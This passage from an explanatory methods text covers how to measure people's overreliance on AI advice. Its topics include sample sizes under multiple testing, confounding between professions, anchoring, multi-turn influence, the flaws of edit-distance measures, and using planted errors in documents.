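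Stricter tests reduce false alarms but require more people. If researchers divide the 5% false-alarm rate equally among ten tests, they need about 604 people per group instead of 356 to detect a difference between 40% and 30%. They need fewer people if they choose in advance one or two characteristics to test and label everything else as exploratory.

### Why a difference between groups is not a cause

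Researchers cannot randomly assign people to professions, as they can to lessons. If nurses accept fewer wrong answers from an AI than the public does, the reason may be that they know more medicine, that they are used to double-checking doses, or that careful people are more likely to become nurses. Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that researchers measured, and it works less well when those measurements are inaccurate.

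Differences in people's first answers can also look like differences in how easily they are persuaded. According to research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often give less weight to advice that is further from their own judgement. If an AI estimates a patient's risk at 80% when it is really 20%, a doctor who first says 25% may dismiss the estimate, while a patient who first says 60% moves towards it. The doctor might have been just as easy to persuade if they had also started at 60%.

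If people with little medical knowledge accept more wrong answers, a company can show them an extra warning without knowing why. But if it plans to teach them medicine, it is assuming that their lack of knowledge causes the errors, and should test the course in a randomised experiment.

### Long conversations and open-ended output

Most of these methods need a single decision and a known right answer, which conversations with chatbots often lack. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's influence can build up over many turns, and that a chatbot may change how someone thinks about a problem without recommending anything. A user may also accept one sentence of a reply and reject the next.

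Researchers can keep a first answer by recording people's decisions before and after the whole conversation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) did this with donations and also coded what people and their advisers said. Correcting for the number of features tested raised one p-value from 0.009 to 0.045. The change in the donation measures influence but not overreliance, because no amount is correct. Researchers could ask for a provisional decision after every few turns to see when the influence happened, but the repeated questions might make people think harder than usual.

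Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text a person kept by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. This measure can badly misjudge overreliance. A nurse who corrects "50 mg" to "5 mg" in an AI-written leaflet fixes the only dangerous mistake by deleting one character, but she would be scored as relying on the AI almost completely. Another nurse could rewrite every sentence, leave the wrong dose in place, and be scored as relying on it very little.

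Planted errors are more informative. Researchers can put the same five mistakes into a long document, ask everyone to revise it, and count how many remain. Each mistake can then be treated like a wrong answer in a simpler experiment, and as in that experiment, one person's responses are correlated. Participants should also mark what they think is wrong, since someone who deletes a paragraph to save space may remove a mistake without noticing it.

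When users write their own questions, they see different errors. An expert who asks precise questions might receive two wrong answers and accept one, while a novice who asks vague questions might receive six and accept three. Both accept half of the errors they see, but the novice accepts three times as many. Researchers who want to compare how well people detect errors should therefore plant the same ones in every conversation. To find out who comes to harm, they should let people write their own questions and count all the errors they accept.

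For open-ended tasks with no right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that overreliance could mean relying on the model and failing to achieve the desired result, which researchers might check days or weeks later. But researchers would again need to know how well each person would have done unaided. A novice who writes a poor grant application with a chatbot might have written a worse one alone. Luck also affects the result, and an expert whose good application is rejected through bad luck has not over-relied. To separate these cases from overreliance, researchers would need novices and experts who wrote their applications without the chatbot, and reviewers who did not know which applications were which.
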